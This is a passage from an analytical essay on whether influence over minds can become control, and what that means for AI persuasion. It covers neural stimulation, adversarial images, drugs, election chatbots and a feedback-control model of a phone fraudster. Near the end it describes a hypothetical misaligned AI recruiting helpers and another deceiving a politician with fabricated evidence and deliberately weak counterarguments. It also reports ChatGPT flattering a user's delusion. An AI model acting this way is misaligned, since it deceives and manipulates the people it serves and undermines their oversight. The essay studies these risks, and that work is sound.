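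The team controlled neurons without touching them, and did so without a complete account of the mechanism, since AlexNet is not a map of V4. Some neuroscientists have questioned how much such networks explain about vision. A member of the team replied, in Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, that the model is useful whether or not anyone understands how it works. The team did need electrodes in the monkeys' brains, first to collect data for the model and then to check the results.

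More recent work can also do without the predictive model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), researchers implanted electrodes in the visual cortex of macaques and chose one responsive site each day. A computer showed the monkey a batch of generated images, each for a tenth of a second, and scored them by how fast the neurons at that site fired. A black-box optimiser then used these scores to propose the next batch, just as it could use sales or clicks.

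Neither experiment changed anything the monkeys believed or wanted, as far as anyone knows. V4 helps process shapes and textures, so a pattern that makes some of its neurons fire unusually fast may simply look odd. Targeting neurons more closely involved in emotion would be more worrying. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) modelled the responses of the human amygdala, which is involved in fear and other emotions, and generated images to activate the models as strongly as possible. An image that strongly activates a model of the amygdala won't necessarily frighten a person, let alone make them act on that fear.

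### Sentences that drive the language network

People usually use sentences, rather than images, to tell others what to do. *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to the brain regions, mostly on the left side, that people use to understand and produce language.

Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. For each sentence, the researchers averaged activity across the language network and the five readers. They also fed the sentences to GPT2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and recorded the list of numbers that one of its inner layers produced for each sentence. They then fitted a simple statistical model to predict brain activity from those numbers. On sentences not used to fit it, the correlation between its predictions and the recordings was 0.38.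 Because of noise, even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.56.

The researchers used this model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources. They picked the 250 with the highest predicted activity, called *drive* sentences, and the 250 with the lowest, called *suppress* sentences. In scans of three new people, the drive sentences produced 85.7 per cent more activity in the language network than the original sentences, and the suppress sentences 97.5 per cent less. Four other people read the sentences in blocks of the same type, and the differences were in the same direction but smaller, at 12.9 per cent more and 56.6 per cent less. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few people, but the model correctly predicted the direction in people whose brain data had not been used to fit it.

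One sentence used to drive activity in the language network was "Turin loves me not, nor will," and a typical sentence used to suppress it was "We were sitting on the couch." Tuckute and colleagues found that activity depended largely on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. The network seems to respond more strongly to strange sentences that almost make sense. A fraudulent message such as "Your bank needs to speak to you" is easy to read and may well produce little activity, but it can still get a frightened customer to pick up the phone and lose their savings.

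The team also tried writing new sentences instead of searching for existing ones. A program started from a random sentence and changed its words step by step to raise or lower the activity the model predicted. In two people, sentences built to raise activity produced 57 per cent more than the original ones, but those built to lower it failed. Many of the new sentences were close to lists of words, which the model had not been trained on. The failure suggests that a predictive model may be wrong about the extreme stimuli it is used to find.

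### A slightly more cat-like omelette

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying the kind of hidden weaknesses that the conjecture proposes. They asked whether the small image changes that fool image-recognition networks also affect people.

A computer can represent each pixel's colour as three numbers from 0 to 255. The researchers altered photographs by changing these numbers by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16, choosing changes that would make a group of networks classify the picture as some other object. They then showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as the viewers liked, and asked which looked more like a particular object. For example, people chose which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, when one had been altered to push the networks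 towards "cat" and the other towards something else.

Viewers picked the version favoured by the networks at a rate above chance. In the experiment that compared two false categories, they did so in 52 per cent of trials with the smallest changes, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A network not used to design the changes did so in 85.3 per cent. Averaged over all four sizes of change in that experiment, the human bias was between 5 and 7 percentage points. When shown a single picture and asked what it was, people made few errors even with the largest changes.

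The effect is therefore tiny, and it appeared when people had no other basis for choosing. But the researchers did not need to measure human brains or choices to design the images. The changes that fooled the networks also affected people. This held for two kinds of network with very different structures, only one of which was loosely modelled on the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle patterns in natural images, and that a resemblance to the brain's anatomy cannot be the main reason.

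*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) had found that people's agreement with networks about deceptive images was weak, varied widely between people and images, and fell to near chance after controlling for educated guesses based on features such as colour. The 2023 experiments address part of this concern. When the researchers showed the same pair of pictures but asked about the other category, viewers changed their answers accordingly, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted picture. The bias may also depend on the network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported later in 2023 that networks trained to resist deceptive images could produce modest image changes that altered what people saw far more strongly.

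These effects may not change what a person believes or does. Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether similar changes could make a politician's face look more trustworthy. Even if they could, voters would still weigh that impression against party, policies and everything else they know about the candidate. A person can also misperceive something without acting on it, as when a stick appears to bend in water. Steering one person would take a much stronger effect than a bias of two percentage points.

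If such an effect exists, research so far suggests that an AI might find it by searching on artificial neural networks, with or without some human data. The conjecture about weaknesses in the brain would then be another argument against the claim that influencing human minds requires understanding the brain.

### Electrodes

Direct intervention in the brain can change behavior without going through the eyes or ears. In 1963 José Delgado, a Spanish neuroscientist at Yale, stood in a bullring in Córdoba with a radio transmitter. When a bull with electrodes in its brain charged at him, he pressed a button and the bull stopped short.

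Newspapers presented this as the taming of an aggressive animal by remote control. Delgado claimed that the stimulation forced the bull to stop and turn, and that it also reduced the bull's urge to attack. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein argued in *Brain Control* (1973) that the forced movement was enough to explain what people had seen. The electrodes were in the caudate nucleus, which helps control movement, and a bull that has to turn in circles cannot complete a charge, however angry it is. The demonstration could not settle which explanation was right, because it did not measure the bull's aggression separately from its movements. Under either explanation, Delgado had only one crude effect, which required surgery on the animal.

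Delgado reported subtler results in people. In *Physical Control of the Mind* (1969), he described a patient who turned his head and body from side to side whenever a particular electrode was active. When asked what he was doing, the patient gave a different reason each time, such as looking for his slippers or having heard a noise. He apparently believed he was moving voluntarily. This is disturbing because it suggests that a person can fail to recognise outside control. But the electrode produced only the movement, and the patient made up the reasons for it. Delgado wrote that stimulation could give an animal a motive to attack or escape but could not coordinate the complicated movements that either requires.

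Combining electrodes with learning gave better control. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues implanted electrodes in rats' brains, some in the areas that receive signals from the whiskers and one in a pathway involved in reward. A pulse that felt like a touch on the left or right whiskers signaled which way to turn, and the researchers stimulated the reward pathway when the rat obeyed. They could then steer rats from a laptop through mazes, over rubble and across brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid. Beyond knowing where to put the electrodes, the team relied mostly on training the rats through reinforcement, as Skinner had.

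Well over 100,000 people have electrodes in their brains as a medical treatment, mostly for Parkinson's disease. In *deep brain stimulation*, a surgeon places thin wires in a precise spot, and a device under the skin of the chest sends pulses through them. The French neurosurgeon Alim-Louis Benabid developed the modern form after noticing, during an operation in 1987, that rapid pulses stopped a patient's tremor. Researchers still dispute why the treatment works, as they do with anaesthesia.

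The effects of electrically stimulating the brain can depend on a distance of millimetres. In a case that Boulos-Paul Bejjani and colleagues published in 1999, surgeons had implanted electrodes in the brain of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they sent current through a contact about two millimetres below the one that helped her movement, they unintentionally made her despair. She began to cry within seconds and said that she no longer wanted to live. Her despair lifted within about 90 seconds after they turned the current off.

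Another accident shows how little control anyone has over the details of what brain stimulation does. In 2014 Mariska Mantione and colleagues described a Dutch patient who developed a passion for Johnny Cash after receiving deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been especially fond of music, but now he listened to almost nothing but Cash, and his interest faded whenever the stimulator ran down. Nobody could have chosen this effect in advance, and nobody knows how to give another patient a particular musical taste. Since this is a single case, it might also have other explanations.

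Doctors have had uneven results when trying to produce a chosen change of mood. In a trial of deep brain stimulation for severe depression, which Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues published in 2017, 90 patients had electrodes implanted in a part of the brain that earlier work had linked to sadness. After six months, 20 per cent of the patients with the current on had improved substantially, compared with 17 per cent of those with it off. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues did much better with one woman whose depression had resisted other treatment. For ten days they stimulated different places in her brain through temporary electrodes and recorded what she felt. They then implanted a device that detected a pattern of activity linked to her worst symptoms and responded by sending a pulse to the place where stimulation had helped most.

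The contrast between the trial and this patient is some of the best evidence that knowledge of an individual's brain adds control, although one success proves little. The team gained this practical knowledge by trying different places in her brain and asking her how she felt, which required surgery and her full cooperation. Anyone who could do this to an unwilling person would already have physical control over them, and would have cruder ways of getting what they wanted.

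### Gambling pills and a trust spray

Drugs reach the brain without surgery, but they spread through all of it. People with Parkinson's disease gradually lose cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Many take *dopamine agonists*, drugs that imitate dopamine and make movement easier. Around 2000, doctors began to report that some patients on these drugs, including some who had never been interested in gambling, were losing their savings in casinos.

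Daniel Weintraub and colleagues surveyed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for compulsive gambling, shopping, sex and binge eating. They reported in 2010 that 17 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one of these behaviours, compared with 7 per cent of those who were not. A survey taken at one moment cannot prove that the drug was responsible, but the link is convincing because many patients recover when they stop taking it or reduce the dose.

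This effect is enormous, since a pill can help ruin a careful person, but the drugs are a poor tool for control. Most patients who take them develop none of these compulsions, and a doctor who wanted to make a patient gamble compulsively could not stop the patient from becoming a compulsive shopper instead. The drug strengthens the pull of some temptation already present in the person's surroundings. Someone who wanted to exploit it would have to get the victim to take it regularly and then supply a temptation, such as a casino, which would itself cause much of the effect.

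Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and bonding between animals, seemed to promise a more specific effect. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo, then had them play a trust game similar to the one in which a computer learned to exploit investors. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 45 per cent handed over the maximum amount, compared with 21 per cent of the 29 given the placebo. Newspapers wrote about a trust hormone, and companies began selling sprays. Such a spray would help con artists if it made strangers trust each other.

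The finding that oxytocin increases trust has not held up. In 2015 Gideon Nave and two colleagues reviewed the attempts to repeat it and found that the combined effect was not reliably different from zero. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues then ran a much larger version of the experiment, with 677 participants, and published it in 2020. They had set the method and analysis in advance, and the team included the economist Ernst Fehr, who had worked on the original experiment. Oxytocin did not increase trust overall. There was weak evidence that it might do so in people who were not very trusting to begin with and had little contact with the other player, but that would need its own test. Researchers also disagree about how much of the hormone gets from the nose to the brain. The original theory was based on a known hormone, known receptors and a plausible account from animal research, but it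 failed to predict what people would do with their money.

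## Why influence falls short of control, and whether it must

Conversation, nudges, drugs and electrodes can all change what people think or do, but none of them has let anyone choose a person's behaviour at will. Ignorance of the brain is one possible explanation. People may also be too hard to fool, predict, reach or turn against their own interests, for reasons unrelated to neuroscience. If any of these other limits cannot be overcome, AI may never control people, even though influencing minds does not require understanding the brain.

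### Epistemic vigilance

In 2010 the anthropologist Dan Sperber, the psychologist Hugo Mercier and several colleagues introduced the term *epistemic vigilance* for the mental habits people use to check who is speaking and whether to believe them. They argue that people judge a speaker's competence, goodwill and past record while still working out what the speaker means.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier first gives an evolutionary argument that people are not gullible. If listeners believed everything, speakers would lie whenever it benefited them, and listeners would do better to stop listening. People still talk to each other, so they must be fairly good at rejecting messages that would harm them. Mercier then argues that most of the mass persuasion campaigns thought to have succeeded in the past actually failed. Nazi radio broadcasts seem to have increased hostility to Jews in places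 with a history of antisemitism and to have backfired in places without one. During the Korean War, Chinese camps subjected thousands of American prisoners to political lectures and pressure to confess, yet only 21 refused to go home afterwards. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections and estimated that canvassing, calls and advertising had an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate.

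Mercier also points out that people can hold a belief without acting on it. In 2016 a rumour spread that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive, and many Americans told pollsters they believed it. One man went there with a rifle to free the children, while other believers left one-star reviews.

This is good evidence that mass control is not easy. But most of it concerns speeches, broadcasts and leaflets, which cannot answer objections. Mercier has argued elsewhere that people do change their minds when they can discuss an argument and have their doubts answered. A conversation with a chatbot that answers every doubt with another fact is closer to that kind of discussion than to a propaganda broadcast.

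In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), Andrew Maynard, who studies emerging technology at Arizona State University, gives a different reason to think AI may be an exception. He argues that people rely on signs that are informative because they take a person effort to produce. Someone who talks fluently about pensions has usually studied them, and someone who spends an hour on a stranger's problem probably cares about it. A chatbot is just as fluent when it is wrong, and being patient takes it no effort. It also earns no commission, so people may not be as suspicious of it as they would be of a salesman. Maynard calls these features "honest non-signals". The chatbot really is fluent and helpful, but these qualities are much weaker evidence that it deserves trust than they would be in a person.

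Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly. He cites the 2025 British experiments as a comparison between AI and human messages, but they compared chatbots with one another. The later contest with champion debaters supports him better, because participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) provides some further support. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with a partner who took the opposite view. Some believed the partner was a person and others knew it was an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. But they gave a different reason from Maynard's. They thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it. People may therefore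 lower their guard for more than one reason, and trust in fluent language may not be the main one.

Maynard expects the effect to weaken when someone has been warned, knows the subject, compares several sources or faces an important decision. Handing over one's savings is such a decision. He also thinks people learn much of their vigilance, so they might learn to distrust chatbots as they learned to distrust advertising. Suspicion already seems to be growing without becoming more accurate. Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) describes an experiment in which 4,100 American adults heard recordings of scam calls. They identified 70.3 per cent of the synthetic voices as machines, but also mistook real human callers for machines about two times in three.

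Vigilance therefore makes people harder to control, especially when much is at stake. It protects them less against a stream of plausible claims that they have no time to check.

### Chaos and correction

Even a persuader everyone trusted would need to know what effect its words would have. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that parts of human behaviour may be impossible to predict, however intelligent the predictor. Their argument relies on chaos, the exponential growth of small uncertainties in some systems. Weather is the standard example. After about ten days, a forecast from a simulation of the atmosphere is less accurate than one based on past records for the same place and season.

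Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether uncertainty at the scale of atoms grows until it affects what a person does. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable. If they are right, a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over anyone.

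Social scientists have found that lives are hard to predict in practice. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades and eviction, for American children and their families when the child was 15. They had nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The best models explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. Complex machine-learning models did little better than a simple formula with four variables.

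These results make it hard to believe that a machine could plan someone's next six years from a data file. But the teams in the challenge made only one forecast and never spoke to the families, while someone trying to influence a person can watch each response and adjust.

Suppose a telephone fraudster wants a victim to stay worried enough to keep talking, but not so worried that she rings her bank. Let *d* be the distance between her level of worry and the level he wants, in arbitrary units, and suppose that any deviation doubles every minute:

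d(t + 1) = 2d(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Here *u* is the effect of what the fraudster says, and *w* is a random disturbance of at most 0.01 in either direction. If he says nothing, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten minutes even without disturbances, so a forecast made at the start of the call is soon useless.

Now suppose that each minute he can judge her worry to within 0.01 and says something that shifts it by −2 times his estimate of *d*. This cancels the old deviation except for his error in judging it, so the new deviation is at most 2 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.03, and it stays within that limit for as long as they talk. He never has to predict more than a minute ahead. The software that steered worms with light made repeated corrections in much the same way.

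The same arithmetic shows that the fraudster depends on frequent contact. If he could speak to her only once every ten minutes, the deviation could reach about 20. Several commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay made both points. One observed that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it instead of predicting its whole path. Another suggested that if steering someone requires constant intervention, a nature retreat might be enough to free them.

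The formula also assumes that the fraudster always has a suitable remark ready and that the victim only reacts, but people have their own aims and adjust what they do to achieve them. The victim can hang up, wait a day or ask her sister, and once she has called the police, no remark will help him. Unpredictability therefore limits control most when contact is brief or when the person can leave.

Chaos limits influence over crowds much less than influence over individuals. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not, which is why people can describe a region's climate without knowing next month's weather. Similarly, a campaign can learn that a message moves 2 per cent of voters without knowing which ones.

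### The missing persuasion in the 2026 midterms

If AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, campaigns should be using it with visible results. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for such results after the American midterm elections that November and found none.

Campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI. More than 90 per cent of it supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). One advertisement showed a Democratic Senate candidate plotting with his allies inside a Trojan horse. Strategists from both parties told NHPR that the advertisements were neither decisive nor memorable. Tadepalli adds that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas effective Republican advertising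 late in the campaign should have led polls to underestimate Republicans.

He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale measuring how far such campaigns spread. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli is right that superhuman persuasion has not visibly changed an election. But most of his evidence concerns something other than what the experiments measured. An AI-made advertisement is a single message, usually based on a human strategist's idea, while the experiments found their largest effects in conversation. The polling error is also too imprecise a measure, because many other causes could have hidden an effect of a point or two.

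The few campaigns that used chatbots to text voters are a closer comparison. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports on Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, whose campaign sent 23,000 texts. About 400 people, or 1.7 per cent, had a conversation with the chatbot. A firm called Vector Political sent more than 3 million texts for its clients, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per cent. One of its partners, who has a commercial interest in the product, said that 10 to 20 per cent of those who replied kept texting for at least an hour.

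Response rates like these could account for most of the gap. In an American experiment before the 2024 election, participants had a short conversation with a chatbot that supported a particular candidate. About one in 25 changed their voting intention, according to David Rand, one of the researchers, in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). If a campaign's chatbot were equally persuasive, texted 100,000 people and got a response from 1.7 per cent, it would have 1,700 conversations and change 68 intended votes. The actual number may be lower, because people who answer a campaign's texts may already have firm opinions.

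Simon likewise argues that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is much harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, with the cost of reaching people included, chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. That saving would help a campaign but would not let it control an electorate. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a similar caveat from the researchers who ran the large experiments. They paid people to engage with the chatbot, while social media users might ignore it.

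Influence may also fall short of control because persuaders compete. Voters hear from both sides, as well as from journalists and friends, so two equally persuasive campaigns might change many minds without changing the result. An observer who saw only the result would conclude that neither campaign had any influence.

Slow adoption explains less about the limited influence of AI advertisements than about that of AI conversation, because campaigns took up AI video very quickly. Spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That implies a total of about $60,000 or less in 2024. Katie Harbath, a political consultant, told CBS News that campaigns' use of chatbots was still experimental.

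If the main obstacle is slow adoption, it may be gone by the next election, whereas competition could last as long as both sides have similar tools. Attention is harder to classify as temporary or lasting, because some people already give it to chatbots without being asked by a campaign. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that before the British local elections in May 2026, nearly 5 per cent of voters had used a chatbot to help them decide how to vote, and one in seven were open to doing so. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to use one before their election in October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often.

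Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transport board near Denver who found that chatbots had no information about his election. He posted profiles of himself and his opponents on an election website so that the chatbots would pick them up. The company that runs a chatbot already has the attention of the voters who use it, without having to do this kind of work.

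### Acting against one's own interest

Getting someone to do something that harms them is much harder than getting them to talk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They object that many tests of persuasion ask participants to give up nothing, or only to donate a small bonus to charity, which people often do anyway.

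A fair test would need to see whether people can be influenced to do something that harms them, and include a comparison with skilled human persuaders. The main studies from 2026 meet these conditions to varying degrees.

| Result | Was the act against the person's interest? | Did researchers compare AI with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on British policy | No; a changed answer costs nothing | Yes, including champion debaters |
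| Donations to Save the Children | Barely; at most £1, for a popular cause | Yes, professional canvassers |
| Choosing a sponsored book | Slightly | No |
| Decisions on finance and health, with a hidden aim | Possibly | No |
| Recorded scam calls | Yes, but imaginary | Yes, human callers |

The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues comes closest to testing control, because the AI raised about three times as much real money as the canvassers did. But a person who gives 30 pence to a children's charity may be doing what they want, so the donations might not show that the AI controlled anyone.

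In the scam experiment, about 16.5 per cent of listeners said they would or might comply. In the version with a cloned voice of a relative in trouble, the figure was as high as 36.1 per cent, but only 6.5 per cent gave a definite yes. Help Net Security points out that participants were rating somebody else's call, without the panic of a real one, and that the cloned voice belonged to a stranger. The realism of the voice made no difference once the researchers accounted for how persuasive the caller was.

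An older experiment on fraud fits the prediction. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent personalised phishing emails to 101 volunteers. Emails that an AI had researched and written by itself were much cheaper to produce than emails by human experts, but got the same share of recipients, 54 per cent, to click the link.

So the prediction is still open, and it is ambiguous in two ways that matter for control. First, if "against their own interest" means against what people believe to be their interest, a liar can avoid the problem by changing that belief, as bank fraudsters do. Second, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience. Coached debaters matched an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, which favours the prediction if the allowance is generous, but nobody will slow the AI down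 outside an experiment.

Future systems could also be more persuasive than current ones. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* suggests that some strategies work well only after more refinement than any human persuader has the time or data for, and that an AI could refine them by learning from millions of conversations with similar people. The evidence so far is mixed, because learning from past conversations helped small chatbots much more than the strongest commercial ones.

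### Delusions and long relationships

Some people do seem to have harmed themselves after weeks of talking to a chatbot. In 2025 *The New York Times* described Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto who had no history of mental illness. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT, he became convinced that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether this was real, and it assured him that it was. He gave up the belief after describing it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

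Other reports describe broken marriages, hospital stays and suicides. If chatbots caused these outcomes, the effects on those people were far larger than any in the experiments. Such cases would also be evidence that people's interests do not always protect them.

How often this happens, and how much of it chatbots cause, is unsettled. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users at the time. But psychosis and mania are common enough that a population of this size would probably include as many people with such signs even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Someone who is becoming delusional may also spend more time with a chatbot as a result. The chatbot might then make the delusion worse, since training on users' approval can reward flattery.

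Randomised experiments have not resolved this, and no ethics committee would let researchers try to induce a delusion. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

These cases would score high for size on the five scales of control, and sometimes for duration. They score very low for reliability, because nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is unaffected, and nobody chose what Brooks would come to believe. They are better evidence that conversation can go badly wrong for a few people than that anyone can direct it.

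### What partial influence could achieve

Influence can change the result of an election without controlling anyone. If one side leads by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, the result reverses when one voter in a hundred switches to the trailing side, even if the other 99 are unaffected.

Suppose 5 per cent of voters ask a chatbot for advice, roughly the share who do so in Britain, and its owner has secretly instructed it to favour one candidate. If one in 25 of those voters switches to that candidate, as in the American experiment, 0.2 per cent of the electorate changes sides and the margin moves by 0.4 points. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by less than 0.3 points, but moving the margin by two points would take conversations with a quarter of the electorate. Timing would also matter, since Vanguard reports that only a third of the American effect remained after a month.

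This arithmetic depends on the assumptions that stated intentions become votes, that people who ask for advice are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that nobody notices the influence. Journalists can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and publish the results, which they cannot do with a canvasser's doorstep conversations. Still, these assumptions are far weaker than those behind any account of mind control, and the chatbot's owner would not need to know which voters had switched.

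An AI pursuing its own aims could also benefit from influence that usually fails. If it spoke to a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to help, it would have a hundred helpers. It would not have to overcome resistance or predict who would agree, because it could move on from anyone who refused. Email fraudsters have long worked this way. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that their absurd stories about Nigerian princes are useful because they put off sceptical readers at once and leave only the most gullible.

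Some of the helpers could be people who are attached to a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. There is no sign that GPT-4o had organised the protests. Drawing on such episodes, some writers on AI risk imagine a likeable AI, not necessarily a brilliant one, that attracts a few capable people and helps them work together. It might get further by supporting an ambitious politician than by recruiting a crowd, since dictators have taken over countries without controlling each of their followers' minds.

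A hundred volunteers are of limited use, though, if none of them has access to anything important. The AI would also have spoken to 999,900 people who refused, and only a few of them would need to report it. Societies adapt to new forms of manipulation, and would-be leaders have rivals who want the same power. Many more would-be dictators have failed than succeeded.

An AI that already advised powerful people would not need a crowd or have to search for helpers. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) imagines a politician whose AI says that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI has been right before, including about an infrastructure bill that the politician wrongly ignored. Over a month, supporting evidence arrives from staff, a think tank and constituents, much of it produced or selected by the same AI. When the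 politician asks for counterarguments, the AI provides the weakest ones. The essay claims only that most people could be led to do something slightly crazy, such as dismissing a loyal adviser, not that anyone could be talked into believing that 1 + 1 = 3. It adds that a few decisions like this could have serious consequences.

Readers of the essay objected that human experts, who are often biased, also advise politicians, and that democracies have survived them. One added that relying on a competent adviser is deference, which is a different problem from persuasion. That distinction is fair but helps the politician very little, because an adviser who usually gives good advice can do a lot of damage with one lie. An AI could also advise thousands of officials at once and decide which documents they see. Brooks turned to a second system, Gemini, and a politician who regularly consults a second,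 unrelated system has some protection unless both systems share an error or an aim.
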